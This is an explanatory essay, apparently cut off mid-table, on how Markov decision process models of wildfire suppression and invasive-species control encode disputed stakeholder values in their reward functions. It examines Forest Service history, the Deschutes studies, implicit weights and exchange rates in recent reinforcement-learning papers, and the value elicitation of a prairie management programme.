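# Optimizing wildfire and invasive species policies when stakeholders disagree on the objective

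## Fires and invasions as repeated decisions with a disputed goal

When lightning starts a fire in a United States national forest, the land's manager must decide whether to suppress it or let it burn. This choice recurs every fire season, and each decision affects how much fuel is left for the next fire. Managers who fight invasive plants and animals face a similar choice at each infested site. Researchers have modeled both problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard mathematical model of repeated choice, and have used computers to search for good decision rules. That search requires a numerical definition of "good", but ecologists, timber companies, home owners and public agencies want different things from the same land.

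The Forest Service made one such choice on 5 July 2021, after lightning set fire to a single tree on a rocky ridge in California's Mokelumne Wilderness. In the USDA Forest Service's *Tamarack Incident Decision* (2021), local staff put the fire at a tenth of an acre, rated the risk as low, estimated the cost at $50,000 and chose to watch it until it burned out. They considered it an undue risk to send crews across steep rock to reach it. According to an agency statement in Wildfire Today (2021), 23 other lightning fires were burning at the time. On 16 July extreme winds drove the fire out of its pocket of fuel. It burned nearly 70,000 acres and destroyed some two dozen structures, according to the USDA Forest Service's *Misconceptions around strategy* (2025). By 17 July the estimated cost had reached $15 million, according to the USDA Forest Service's *Decision for 'Tamarack'* (2021).

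One bad outcome does not show that the choice was wrong, because a manager has to judge a rule for fires like this one over decades and across all the fires it applies to, including those that go out by themselves. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) names timber companies, home owners and wildlife biologists among the parties to the dispute. Their interests differ roughly as follows.

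| Outcome | If crews suppress the fire | If the manager lets it burn | Who has most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting expense | High at once | Little now beyond monitoring | The agency and taxpayers |
| Smoke | Usually fewer smoky days now | More smoky days now | Home owners |
| Timber | Standing trees survive | Some or all of the trees die | Timber companies and mills |
| Fuel for later fires | Keeps building up | Falls for some decades | Whoever faces the next fire |
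| Habitat and recreation | Forest grows denser | Light fires keep it open; severe ones kill it | Wildlife biologists, hikers |

A surface fire clears the undergrowth and leaves old ponderosa pines alive, but a crown fire climbs into the canopy and often kills the whole stand.

### The parts of the model

The state of an MDP describes the landscape when the manager makes a decision. McGregor and colleagues divided part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon into about one million pixels, each with 13 variables that influence how fire spreads. The action is what the manager does, which here is either to suppress the fire or to let it burn. The transition is the step to the next state. Nobody knows how long the wind will blow or where lightning will strike next, so the model gives a probability to each landscape that could follow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the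 present state and the action. A fire from forty years ago affects them only if the fuel variables capture what it left on the ground.

The reward is a number that scores each step, with costs as negative amounts. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for example "suppress if fuel is heavy and the forecast shows no rain within eight days". The horizon is the length of time over which the rewards count, and the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. If a policy π yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on over h steps, its value is the expected discounted return:

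$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t \, r_t\right]$$

The sum runs over the steps t, starting at 0, and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so the first reward counts in full. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all the histories that chance could produce. Researchers estimate this average by running a simulator many times under the same policy, adding up the discounted rewards of each simulated history, or trajectory, and taking the mean. The optimizer searches for the policy with the highest value.

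*Allowing a wildfire to burn* (Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues, 2013) uses a 100-year horizon and a discount rate of 4 percent a year, taken from Forest Service policy. At that rate, a dollar of cost 25 years from now counts as 37 cents today, and a dollar in 100 years as about 2 cents. The discount rate largely determines how much the people who will live with the forest in a century count relative to those who live with it now, even though it looks like a technical setting.

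### Two fires, ten years apart

In an example with invented figures, one fire burns today and a second burns the same ground in ten years. Suppressing the first fire costs $1 million. Letting it burn costs $1.5 million in smoke damage and closed campgrounds. The second fire costs $4 million if crews suppressed the first, because the fuel is still there, and $1 million if they let it burn. At 4 percent a year, the discount factor for ten years is 0.67.

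- Suppress: 1 + 0.67 × 4 = $3.68 million
- Let burn: 1.5 + 0.67 × 1 = $2.17 million

Suppression is cheaper by half a million dollars if only today's bill counts, but letting the fire burn is cheaper by about $1.5 million over both periods. Counting $2 million of timber that the first fire would kill, and that crews could otherwise save both times, raises the cost of letting it burn to $4.17 million and makes suppression cheaper. The forest and the fires are the same, so the answer changes only because the timber is now counted. Timing can also reverse the answer. Without the timber, but with the second fire 50 years away, suppression costs $1.54 million in total and letting the fire burn costs $1.64 million.

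Houtman and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a much more detailed simulation of 72,164 hectares of the Deschutes. They drew 500 possible first fires, gave each one 50 random 100-year futures, and ran every future twice, once with the first fire suppressed and once with it left to burn. They assumed that crews would fight all later fires. Letting the first fire burn reduced the present value of later suppression costs by an average of $2.47 million. The savings were largest when a big first fire had cleared the ground where a second one started soon afterwards in severe weather. The effect mostly disappeared after about 25 years. In a few runs, later costs rose because young regrowth can carry fire faster than an older stand.

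Then they roughly estimated the value of the timber that would burn, at about $18 million on average. This turned the saving into a net loss of about $15 million, and only 23 of the 500 fires were still worth leaving alone. The timber figure is an upper bound because it assumes that the whole area is managed for timber and that there is no salvage logging. The calculation also leaves out habitat, restoration and recreation, all of which matter in this forest, so neither the saving nor the loss is enough to decide whether fires there should burn. I think the exercise does show fairly clearly, even in simulation, that counting one more item can turn a defensible saving into a loss six times as large.

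### From total suppression to several objectives

The Forest Service has changed the goal of its fire policy several times. At the start of the twentieth century, some foresters favoured light burning, which meant setting small fires to clear fuel and improve game habitat, while Gifford Pinchot, the agency's first head, wanted to keep fire out. The fires of August 1910 ended that debate. They killed more than 90 people, 78 of them firefighters, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*, and Congress doubled the agency's budget the next year. A 1908 law already required the government to reimburse whatever the agency spent on suppression, so the agency had no effective budget limit.

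Wildfire policy had an explicit objective early on, at least on paper. In 1916 R. Headley of the Forest Service argued that spending on a fire should be in proportion to the values at risk. In 1925 W. N. Sparhawk refined this into the "least cost plus loss" model, which minimizes the sum of firefighting costs and fire damage. The Natural Hazards Center's *Wildfire Management in the U.S. Forest Service* (2005), a short history by Geoffrey Donovan and Thomas Brown of the Forest Service, describes how the agency moved away from this objective. Bad fire seasons around 1930 persuaded managers that they had not been aggressive enough, and the New Deal then gave them a huge supply of labour. Under the "10 AM policy" of 1935, crews had to aim to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning, whatever the land was worth.

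The area burned each year did fall, from a peak of 50 million acres in 1930 to roughly 3 million by 1966. But fuel built up in forests that frequent light fires used to clear, and spending rose without a matching fall in damage. Around 1970, Forest Service staff in Montana and northern Idaho began to consider letting some wilderness fires burn, an idea that "appeared heretical" to many (Forest History Today, 2014). The agency nevertheless started a programme to do so in 1972, and in 1978 it scrapped the 10 AM policy, officially ending suppression at all costs. For its first 57 years, Sparhawk's model had no term for the benefits of fire. In 1982, Althaus and Mills replaced its "loss" with "net value change", which can be positive.

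A 1995 federal policy accepted that some lightning fires should burn outside wilderness areas too, but managers still rarely let them. According to the Natural Hazards Center history, one reason is that the losses from a mistake are large and immediate, while the benefits of letting a fire burn lie mostly in the future. Discounting those benefits makes letting a fire burn less attractive. Fires that escaped control, as at Yellowstone in 1988, had also reduced enthusiasm for the practice. Until 2009, managers had to give each fire a single objective, either suppression or benefit to the land. The USDA and Department of the Interior's *Guidance for Implementation of Federal Wildland Fire Management Policy* (2009) removed that restriction. Crews could now fight one flank of a fire to protect houses while another flank burned for ecological reasons, provided that human life came first.

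### The Timber Wars

The dispute over the purpose of federal forests in the Pacific Northwest went well beyond fire. McGregor and colleagues cite the "Timber Wars" of the 1990s, bitter and occasionally violent conflicts over forest management, as a reason for building their simulator. They hoped that rival groups would use it to explore policies together and negotiate. *Twenty-five years of the Northwest Forest Plan* (Spies, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes how lawsuits on behalf of endangered species led courts in the early 1990s to halt timber harvests on 10 million hectares of federal land. The government responded in 1994 with the Northwest Forest Plan, which put biodiversity ahead of timber but also promised a predictable harvest.

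Harvests in those federal forests fell by 80 to 90 percent, and mills closed. The plan protected the remaining old growth from clearcutting, but the northern spotted owl, the species at the centre of the dispute, kept declining, partly because the barred owl was moving into its range and competing with it. The spotted owl also complicates fire policy because it nests in dense, many-layered forest, which now burns severely in the drier parts of the region, where fires used to be frequent. A manager who thins the trees there to reduce fire danger may also remove owl habitat.

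### Invasions as the same kind of problem

Invasive species control has the same structure, with the species spreading instead of fire. *PAC Optimal MDP Planning with Application to Invasive Species Management* (Taleghan, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) models tamarisk, a Middle Eastern plant that crowds out native vegetation along rivers in the dry western United States. The state is how many growing places on each stretch of river hold tamarisk, native plants or nothing. At each step the manager can leave a stretch alone, try to kill the tamarisk, or kill it and plant natives. Seeds then spread, mostly downstream. The model assigns a cost of 1.0 to every invaded stretch and 0.1 to every place that tamarisk occupies, compared with 0.5 for an eradication attempt and 0.9 for restoration. These costs already reflect a judgment about how bad tamarisk is. The conflict is explicit in other cases,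 such as *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), which compares ways of removing alien crayfish, including draining the water and applying a biocide, on the chance of eradication, cost and environmental impact.

### Facts, values and authority

People who argue about a fire may be arguing about what is true, what matters, or who gets to decide. After the Tamarack Fire, many members of the public blamed an unofficial "let burn" policy, a factual claim that records can test. The USDA Forest Service's *Researchers put the "let burn" narrative to the test* describes a search through 940 candidate fires from 2009 to 2020 that found 32 resembling Tamarack. Managers initially intended to use the fire to benefit the land in only six of the 32, and those six destroyed a total of four structures. More often, managers had held back because of the danger to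 firefighters. The finding is not conclusive, because the agency was studying itself and used forms that offer managers only four categories for their intentions, but better records could improve it.

Better records would not settle a dispute over values. A homeowner with asthma and a hiker who loves open pine forest can accept the same forecast of smoke and regrowth and still want different policies. The United States Geological Survey spent nearly a decade on adaptive management of the Tallapoosa River, changing the flow, monitoring the results and adjusting again. According to *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (2023), how best to serve both habitat and recreation remained a central controversy. Noisy observations and delayed effects also left some facts uncertain, but part of the disagreement was about how much recreation is worth.

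An MDP includes the manager's actions but not who was entitled to choose the reward, and that authority can also be disputed. McClintock (2021), in *Sorry, Forest Service*, an opinion article by a California congressman, repeats a sheriff's account that the state fire agency had sent a crew to put out the Tamarack Fire and that the Forest Service told it to stand down. Whether or not this happened, the complaint is about who should have made the final decision. Under the 2009 guidance, land management plans set the objectives for federal land. The agencies prepare these plans with public participation, and an agency administrator approves them. Tribal, state or local governments are responsible for fires in buildings. Courts also intervened in the Timber Wars.

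*Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) similarly separates knowledge of how a system works from judgments about which outcomes are desirable. Optimization can handle uncertainty about how the system works, because the expectation in the formula averages over what might happen, but it still needs someone to judge the outcomes. If one policy brings fewer smoky days and another more habitat, no calculation can rank them until someone says how many smoky days a given gain in habitat is worth. Leaving habitat out is also a judgment, because it gives habitat a weight of zero. A modeller could assign probabilities to rival reward functions and average those as well, but this requires a common scale for the satisfaction of home owners and biologists, and choosing that scale is a value judgment too.

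When stakeholders disagree on the objective, researchers can at least represent the disagreement. McGregor and colleagues saw only one defensible reward function for suppression costs and timber revenue, which have market prices, but many possible ones once air, water, ecology and recreation are included. They therefore wrote four reward functions to approximate the interests of different stakeholder groups and computed a policy for each. Someone with authority over the forest would still have to choose among the four.

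## How a wildfire reward function was built and what it leaves out

The reward functions for the Deschutes grew out of "least cost plus net value change", the 1982 revision of Sparhawk's economic model. Houtman and colleagues applied it to a single decision, whether to let one fire burn, and valued everything in dollars. Four years later McGregor and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team, kept the simulator but replaced the dollar total with five components, most of which have no market price.

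### Cost plus net value change

The formula compares two histories of the same forest. In history S crews suppress the first fire, and in history B they let it burn. In each year t the land yields some value r (timber, habitat, recreation or anything else that someone can price) and fire crews cost some amount c. At the end of the horizon, in year T, the forest itself is still worth V. The gain from letting the fire burn is then:

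$$\Delta v = \left[c_0^S + (r_0^B - r_0^S)\right] + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} e^{-it}(r_t^B - r_t^S) - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} e^{-it}(c_t^B - c_t^S) + e^{-iT}(V_T^B - V_T^S)$$

The factor e^(−it) discounts later years at the rate i. With i at 4 percent it does the same work as a γ of about 0.96 per year. (The published equation has the two r₀ terms the other way round, which contradicts both the definition of v and the explanation printed below it.)

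The first bracket covers the present year. Letting the fire burn saves the whole cost of fighting it, but the land loses whatever the flames destroy, so the bracket is positive only when the saving exceeds the extra damage. The next term adds up the change in what the land yields afterwards. This change can be negative or positive, because a burnt stand may produce nothing for decades, but the gap in the fuel may also save neighbouring stands from a later fire. The term after that subtracts the change in later firefighting costs, since lower costs are a gain. The last term compares the forests that remain at the end of the two histories. A manager who accepts the formula lets the fire burn when Δv is above zero.

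Houtman and colleagues measured only the change in later firefighting costs. They found an average saving of $2.47 million, or $34 per hectare, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $2.36 million to $2.59 million. The interval is narrow because they ran 25,000 pairs of simulations. It accounts for random variation in weather and lightning, but not for errors in the assumptions, such as how many years a burnt stand needs before it can carry fire again.

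On this measure alone, burning saved money on average over the 50 futures for 91.2 percent of the 500 fires, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The largest saving was nearly $5.8 million. Small fires saved almost nothing because they cleared little fuel. In 2,294 of the 25,000 pairs, the first fire did not change later costs.

Adding timber reduced the share of fires worth letting burn to 4.6 percent. A large fire clears more fuel and so saves more later, but it also kills more trees, and the trees were worth far more than the savings. For ponderosa pine, the team assumed that a surface fire does no damage to timber and that a crown fire destroys the stand. For lodgepole pine, they assumed that even a surface fire halves the next harvest. The few fires still worth letting burn were therefore mostly surface fires in ponderosa pine, and smaller than average. The published net loss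 is $15.06 million, but subtracting $2.47 million of savings from $18.08 million of lost timber gives $15.61 million. The authors do not explain the gap, but they may have credited the avoided cost of fighting the first fire, which belongs in the first bracket.

The formula counts no firefighting cost for a fire that crews leave alone, by definition. It also omits the cost of monitoring such a fire, because the team could not reasonably estimate it. They expected that cost to be small, since the area has many roads and little to protect except timber. Staff at the Tamarack Fire also expected low costs.

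The authors wrote that computing a full policy would require "a more comprehensive and credible model of values at risk".

### Five components

McGregor and colleagues supplied a broader but simple list of values. Their suppression component is the expense of fighting a fire, which rises with the area burned and the number of days the fire lasts. The expense is zero if crews leave the fire alone, although such fires usually last longer.

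The timber component depends on the board feet harvested (a board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and an inch thick). A scheduling program inside the simulator selects which stands loggers cut, following existing forest practice rules. The scheduler often produced large harvests after a fire, because of the way its rules interact with the size, age and species of the trees. Fire therefore often increases the timber score in the 2017 reward, which counts what loggers cut, whereas the 2013 estimate counted burned timber as a loss. Both are reasonable measures of timber, but they can push a policy in opposite directions.

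The ecology component is based on an official restoration target for the Deschutes, a distribution of vegetation like the one managers believe existed before Europeans arrived. The score depends on the squared deviation of the simulated forest from that target. After decades of fire suppression, the forest has much more vegetation than the target, so fires tend to improve the score, but logging does too.

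Squaring the deviation from a vegetation target gives more credit for reducing a large excess than for reducing a small one by the same amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forest has 50 percent more vegetation than its target and loses one point for each squared percentage point of deviation. Reducing the excess from 50 to 40 percent gains 900 points (2,500 less 1,600), while reducing it from 10 percent to zero gains only 100, although both remove the same amount of vegetation. The penalty is also the same for a forest that is 10 percent too thin as for one that is 10 percent too dense, and an ecologist may or may not agree with either of these weightings.

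The air quality component subtracts an amount from the reward for each day a wildfire burns. The stated reason is that smoke brings many complaints from home owners. As described, the component does not depend on where the smoke goes, how thick it is or how many people breathe it, so a day of thin smoke over empty forest counts as much as a day of thick smoke over a town.

The final component, recreation, is the squared deviation from a second vegetation target, the open stands of old ponderosa pine that hikers and campers prefer. The restoration target also calls for less vegetation than the forest has now, so a light fire in the right place can improve both scores. Any reward function that includes both components therefore counts some of the same thinning twice. This can be defended, because hikers and ecologists are different people with separate claims, but it makes the weight given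 to open forest depend partly on how many components the modellers happened to divide it into.

### Four constituencies

From these components the team assembled a reward function for each of three constituencies and a composite of everything.

| Reward function | Suppression cost | Timber | Ecology | Air quality | Recreation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
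| Politics | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Home owners | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Timber | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The politics function represents a decision maker who does not have to pay for firefighting, similar to the Forest Service's position under the 1908 reimbursement law. The timber function represents companies that care about their harvest and the money they spend protecting it. This fits a company that owns its forest, but on national forest land the federal government pays most of the firefighting costs. A timber company that wanted logs from the Deschutes and left the firefighting to taxpayers would have a reward function that included only timber.

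The paper names wildlife biologists among the parties to the conflict, but none of its constituencies represents them. The ecology component appears only in the politics and composite functions, alongside at least three other components. McGregor and colleagues do not report surveying the people concerned. They also write of the relative weight each constituency places on the components, but their table shows only whether each component is included.

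### The weights inside an unweighted sum

The composite is "an unweighted sum" of costs and revenues. But dollars, smoky days and squared distances have no natural common unit, so adding them requires a weight for each, and the choice of units sets those weights even when nobody chooses them deliberately. The invented example below has two plans and only two components.

| | Suppression cost | Smoky days | Total with cost in dollars | Total with cost in millions of dollars |
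|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $5 million | 10 | −5,000,010 | −15 |
| Plan B | $1 million | 40 | −1,000,040 | −41 |

Plan A costs $4 million more than Plan B but avoids 30 smoky days. If cost and smoky days are added without explicit weights, the unit of cost determines which plan wins. Plan B wins easily when cost is measured in dollars, because a smoky day counts as much as one dollar, but Plan A wins when cost is measured in millions of dollars, because a smoky day then counts as much as a million dollars. The plans tie when a smoky day is valued at about $133,000 ($4 million divided by 30), so anyone who prefers Plan A in effect values a smoky day at more than that, and anyone who prefers Plan B values it at less.

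A reward with components c₁, c₂ and so on has the form w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, and "unweighted" means that every w is 1. Recording a component in units a thousand times smaller multiplies its number by a thousand, which has the same effect as raising its weight from 1 to 1,000. For the squared components, the trade-off against other components varies even after someone has chosen the units, because the value of one more step towards the target depends on how far the forest is from it.

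McGregor and colleagues do not print the penalty for a smoky day or the scale of the two vegetation scores, so a reader cannot work out how many dollars of suppression cost equal one smoky day in the composite. Their table's caption is also ambiguous, since it describes the sum as covering the costs and revenues "produced for the constituencies". If that means the three groups' functions were added together, timber, smoke and recreation would count twice, and suppression cost and ecology once. The table suggests that each counts once. Either sum could be called unweighted, and the two could favour different policies.

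*BoreaRL* (2025), which presents a simulated environment for managing northern forests, describes a fixed-weight sum as a common approach to conflicting objectives, but says that every new trade-off requires training a new agent. This gives people a reason to settle the weights early and leave them unchanged. McGregor and colleagues tried to remove this obstacle for wildfire by making it fast to change a reward and recompute the policy.

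### Lives and houses

None of the five components covers lives or houses. The home owner function includes only smoke and recreation, so a fire that burned down a hundred homes would lower a policy's score only through smoky days and any damage to the forest hikers prefer.

The choice of site partly explains this. Houtman and colleagues wanted a place where managers might let a fire burn, so they picked the southern part of the Fort Rock Ranger District, which is fairly far from concentrated housing and in a forest that has restoration as one of its official objectives. McGregor and colleagues say they used the Deschutes because of its restoration goal. Most fires on such land would never reach a house, so a term for houses would usually be zero.

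I think this is a fair defence of the studies but a poor basis for using their rewards anywhere else. It is also incomplete for the study site, because the town of La Pine lies within 32 kilometres. Houtman and colleagues include risk to adjacent properties among the objectives a fuller analysis would have to consider. The Tamarack Fire showed that a fire that starts in wilderness can still reach buildings. A reward term for houses matters most for the rare fires that travel a long way, and an average over thousands of futures can include what those fires destroy only if the reward has a term for it.

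Housing affects the 2013 figures in one indirect way. For large fires, the team used a statistical equation that predicts suppression cost per hectare from the dryness of the fuel, the terrain, the size of the fire, the distance to the nearest town and the value of housing within 32 kilometres. They used the same values for the last two, taken from La Pine, for every fire. Nearby houses therefore raise the estimated cost of fighting all large fires, but the calculation doesn't account for whether a fire is heading towards the town or whether it burns any houses.

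A remote site does not protect firefighters either, since steep, roadless ground can make their work more dangerous, as it did at Tamarack. These models count only the money spent on suppression. Leaving out firefighters' lives biases them toward suppression, while leaving out houses and the cost of monitoring biases them toward letting fires burn. These biases may not cancel, and their relative size will vary from forest to forest. The models also leave out water, although McGregor and colleagues list it among the outcomes that have no market price.

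They expected to have missed things, and designed the optimizer to work with MDPvis, their visualization program, in which users can write further reward functions. They hoped that watching simulated forests under different policies would reveal missing parts of the reward. A home owner who saw the home owner function would probably soon notice that it leaves out homes. Users can reweight only what the simulator records, so to correct this, someone would first have to add a map of the houses and a model of when they catch fire.

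### What a quarter each implies

Some modellers do put deaths into the reward, and then the formula has to give them an exchange rate. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained a program to assign tactics to ten firefighting aircraft in a simulator from the German Aerospace Center. The program earns the change, every ten minutes, in this score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - 0.25\left(\frac{\text{burnt area}}{\text{maximum}} + \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{maximum}} + \frac{\text{emissions}}{\text{maximum}} + \frac{\text{casualties}}{\text{maximum}}\right) - \text{escape}$$

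Casualties here are deaths, and their maximum is the region's population. Escape is 1 if the fire leaves the region and 0 if it does not. Dividing each kind of damage by its maximum gives a fraction between 0 and 1, so damages measured in different units can be added together. Giving each a weight of one quarter looks even-handed.

Take a region with a maximum burnt area of 100 square kilometres and 10,000 residents. One square kilometre is a hundredth of the maximum area, and 100 deaths are a hundredth of the maximum deaths. Each lowers the score by 0.0025. With everything else equal, the formula therefore treats one square kilometre of burnt land as exactly as bad as 100 deaths. The published maxima for the three simulated regions give these rates:

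| Region | Maximum burnt area | Maximum deaths | Deaths equal to 1 sq km burnt | Cost equal to one death | CO₂ equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, California | 90.87 sq km | 300,000 | about 3,300 | €0.64 million | 0.44 tonnes |
| Pyrenees | 99.38 sq km | 10,000 | about 101 | €1.75 million | 236 tonnes |
| Salamis, Greece | 41.46 sq km | 6,000 | about 145 | €2.33 million | 119 tonnes |

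Burning a square kilometre lowers the score as much as a certain number of deaths, which is the number of residents divided by the area that can burn, or roughly the region's population density. Each death therefore counts for less against burnt area in a more densely populated region, and a death in the Palisades scenario weighs about a thirty-third as much as one in the Pyrenees. According to the paper, the real Palisades fire of January 2025 killed 12 people. Twelve deaths would lower the score by 0.00001, as much as burning 0.36 hectares, about half a football pitch.

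These rates treat each kind of damage separately, but real fires cause several kinds at once. When a built-up area burns in the simulator, deaths and costs rise together, and when forest burns, emissions and burned area rise together. The program's decisions therefore never come down to 3,300 lives against a square kilometre of scrub alone.

The escape penalty matters more. It subtracts a full point, as much as all four kinds of damage at their maximum, with the whole region burnt and every resident dead. By the formula alone, reducing the chance of escape by one percentage point in the Palisades scenario offsets 12,000 deaths. This term seems to have largely determined the scores. In that scenario, each method's average score was within about 0.02 of the share of fires it contained. Random tactics contained 87.9 percent and scored 0.860, while the program trained there contained 98.1 percent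 and scored 0.972. Çetinkaya and colleagues also attribute most of the differences in average score to how many fires each method contained. In practice, they had trained a program to stop fires from escaping, which is a sensible goal, and the quarter weights had little effect.

The training also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 for every ten-minute step. This is a common setting in machine learning, but over a 24-hour fire it makes a death in the last ten minutes count about a quarter as much as a death in the first ten.

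The authors call their measure "notional" and used it to study whether a program trained on one region's fires still performs well in another, not to propose public policy. Almost any consistent score would work for testing this kind of robustness. They also warn that people who use such systems should audit them, and give the neglect of protected populations as an example of what could go wrong. An auditor could start by calculating the exchange rates in the formula, which takes only a few divisions.

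### Rewards in other recent firefighting studies

Most recent reinforcement-learning work on firefighting uses narrower rewards. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.) *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces FLARE, a simulated fire on a 64-by-64 grid, to measure how much each member of a team contributes to the result. Eight crews and aircraft share a reward equal to minus the burning added at each step. The reward counts every cell the same and has no term for lives, houses, money or the benefits of fire. An episode covers one fire and ends after at most 100 steps, so it can't show how clearing fuel would weaken a later fire. In economic terms, this is Sparhawk's model without the cost or the 1982 correction. Using a single number makes each member's contribution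 easier to measure, and the omissions are harmless as long as nobody treats the trained policy as advice about a forest.

That excuse is weaker for a system meant for emergency managers. Mathur, Manjunath and colleagues (2026) open *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* by citing $14.7 billion in property losses and over $3 billion in suppression spending in the United States in 2023, but they train a simulated firefighting helicopter with a reward that includes neither. The helicopter gains reward for putting out burning cells, preventing spread and staying near the fire front, and loses reward for fire growth, delay and hovering over burnt ground. In the comparison they show, the trained helicopter held the fire to 1,529 cells with 18 drops, against 4,931 cells and 47 drops for a simple rule that ignored the state of the fire. The system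 is offered to decision makers through a website and its reports suggest evacuation advisories, although the policy that recommends drops was trained without information on where people live.

Staying near the fire front has no value in itself. Programmers add terms like this, a practice called reward shaping, because a learner that earns points only at the end of a long task may never find out what works. Shaping terms are part of the same formula as the real goals, so their relative sizes can be misleading. In the aerial firefighting task of *HIVEX* (2025), a collection of simulated environments for training teams of agents, the penalty is 50 points for fire close to the village and 100 for flying off the map. Steering to the surrounding water earns 100 points, but the end of the whole fire earns only 10. Read as values, these figures make leaving the map twice as bad as endangering the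 village. The designers presumably only wanted the aircraft to stay on the map and fetch water, but a learner receives a single total and can't separate the shaping terms from the goals.

The wildfire task in *PLATO* (2026), a study of teams whose members and tasks change, adds points for each fire the agents put out and subtracts points for each fire that burns itself out. New fires start at random, so the total depends on how many there were. The total works for comparing two methods on the same fires, but it is a misleading measure of how well a forest did, because a season of twenty fires, all extinguished, scores higher than a season of two.

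Power companies face a related decision about whether to cut electricity in dangerous weather to keep their lines from starting fires. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Raut, Zhao and Moreira, 2026) models this decision as an MDP whose reward adds up the cost of buying energy, operating switches and failing to supply customers. The reward leaves out fire damage. When an overloaded line fails in the simulation, the company pays only for the lost supply, so the policy avoids dangerous loads only as far as they threaten supply.

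The price of an outage also varies widely between their two test networks. In the first, an undelivered megawatt-hour costs $10, the same as buying one, so counting only those two charges, the reward is the same whether or not a household has power. In the second, an undelivered megawatt-hour costs $2,000 and buying one costs $200. Raut and colleagues were testing whether their method handles realistic patterns of line failure, and they do not discuss the choice of prices. Their introduction notes that shutoffs fall hardest on medically vulnerable people and poor households, but the reward puts the same price on each undelivered megawatt-hour, regardless of who loses it or what they needed it for.

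## Whose values were asked for, and how

McGregor and colleagues wrote their four wildfire reward functions as approximations and reported no survey, so it is unclear whether a home owner in central Oregon would accept the home owner function. Other researchers and some agencies have asked people directly, using quite different questions.

| Case | Who answered | The question | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
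| Wildfire constituencies, 2017 | Nobody outside the research team | None | Four lists of reward components |
| Prairie programme | 25 agency staff on the goal, five to seven agency biologists on the numbers | How satisfying is each change in native plant cover, given what it cost? | A utility from 0 to 1 |
| Fire-manager survey | 583 federal fire managers | Which of these three strategies would you choose? | Rates of exchange, such as dollars spent per dollar of homes saved |
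| Federal wildfire risk assessments | Senior land managers | How important is each resource compared with the most important one? | Percentage weights |
| Cognitive maps | 111 people in central Oregon | What affects wildfire risk, and how? | Chains of cause and effect |
| Glen Canyon fish control | Agencies and tribes | What are your goals, and how much does each matter here? | Separate weights for each participant |

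### The prairie programme's objective

The introduced grasses smooth brome and Kentucky bluegrass have overrun much of the native prairie that the US Fish and Wildlife Service owns in the northern Great Plains. *Native Prairie Adaptive Management* (Gannon, Shaffer and Moore, 2013) describes how the Service and the US Geological Survey built a model that recommends a treatment for each site every year. In the drier, mixed-grass part of the region, a manager can leave a site alone (the programme calls this "rest"), graze it, burn it, or graze and burn it.

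In July 2008, 25 of the Service's managers, biologists and project leaders, from 19 refuges, met to define the objective. They considered the diversity of native plant species, the physical structure of the vegetation, how the ecosystem functions, and animals for which the Service has a special responsibility, such as ducks. They dropped all of these as separate goals and agreed that the objective should be to increase the share of native grasses and forbs (broad-leaved flowering plants) on native sod while minimizing cost.

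Native cover is a practical objective because staff can measure it quickly in the field and a model can predict it. However, a site with five native species scores the same as one with fifty if the natives cover the same share of the ground. The objective accounts for ducks only to the extent that native cover suits them.

### Turning native cover and cost into one number

An optimizer also needs numbers for how much native cover is worth a burn. Gannon and colleagues got these numbers from the Service's biologists on the project's science team. They say there were six of these biologists but thank seven by name. Five answered the first exercise and seven answered the second.

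In the first exercise, each biologist drew a curve showing how many points each level of native cover was worth. Cover of 0 percent was worth 0 points, cover of 100 percent was worth 100, and the biologist filled in the values between. Four of them did this in steps of roughly ten percentage points. The fifth used bisection, which means naming the cover worth half as much as full cover, then halving the intervals on either side in the same way.

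Four of the five biologists had similar curves, which rose slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. These four gave 50 percent cover between 60 and 75 points. The fifth gave it only 25 points and did not reach 50 points until 70 percent cover. The team took the median score at each level of cover and divided the resulting curve into four bands of roughly equal value: 0–30, 30–45, 45–60 and 60–100 percent cover.

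The median keeps one unusual answer from shifting the result, but here the unusual answer reflected a different view of what a good prairie is. The fifth biologist assigned more than 60 of the 100 points to native cover above 60 percent. The model treats all sites in that range the same, whether they have 61 or 99 percent native cover.

The second exercise brought in cost. The biologists ranked eight outcomes, each pairing one of four changes in cover with either the cheapest treatment (rest) or the most expensive (burning and grazing in the same year). The team had already agreed on the best and worst outcomes, so each biologist only had to order the other six. Each then gave a difference of 1 to the neighbouring pair in the ranking that was hardest to tell apart, and rated the differences between other neighbours as multiples of it. In one completed worksheet the differences were 1, 5,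 2, 10, 5, 20 and 15. These add up to 58, so on a scale from 0 to 100 each unit is worth 100/58, or about 1.7 points, and the second-best outcome scores 98.

In the table below, "poor" means 0–30 percent native cover and "good" means 60–100 percent.

| Change in the prairie | Treatment | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor to good | Rest | 100 (fixed) | 100 | 100 (fixed) |
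| Poor to good | Burn and graze | 85 | 91 | 99 |
| Stays good | Rest | 75 | 95 | 99 |
| Stays good | Burn and graze | 55 | 84 | 90 |
| Stays poor | Rest | 20 | 40 | 69 |
| Stays poor | Burn and graze | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Good to poor | Rest | 0 | 10 | 26 |
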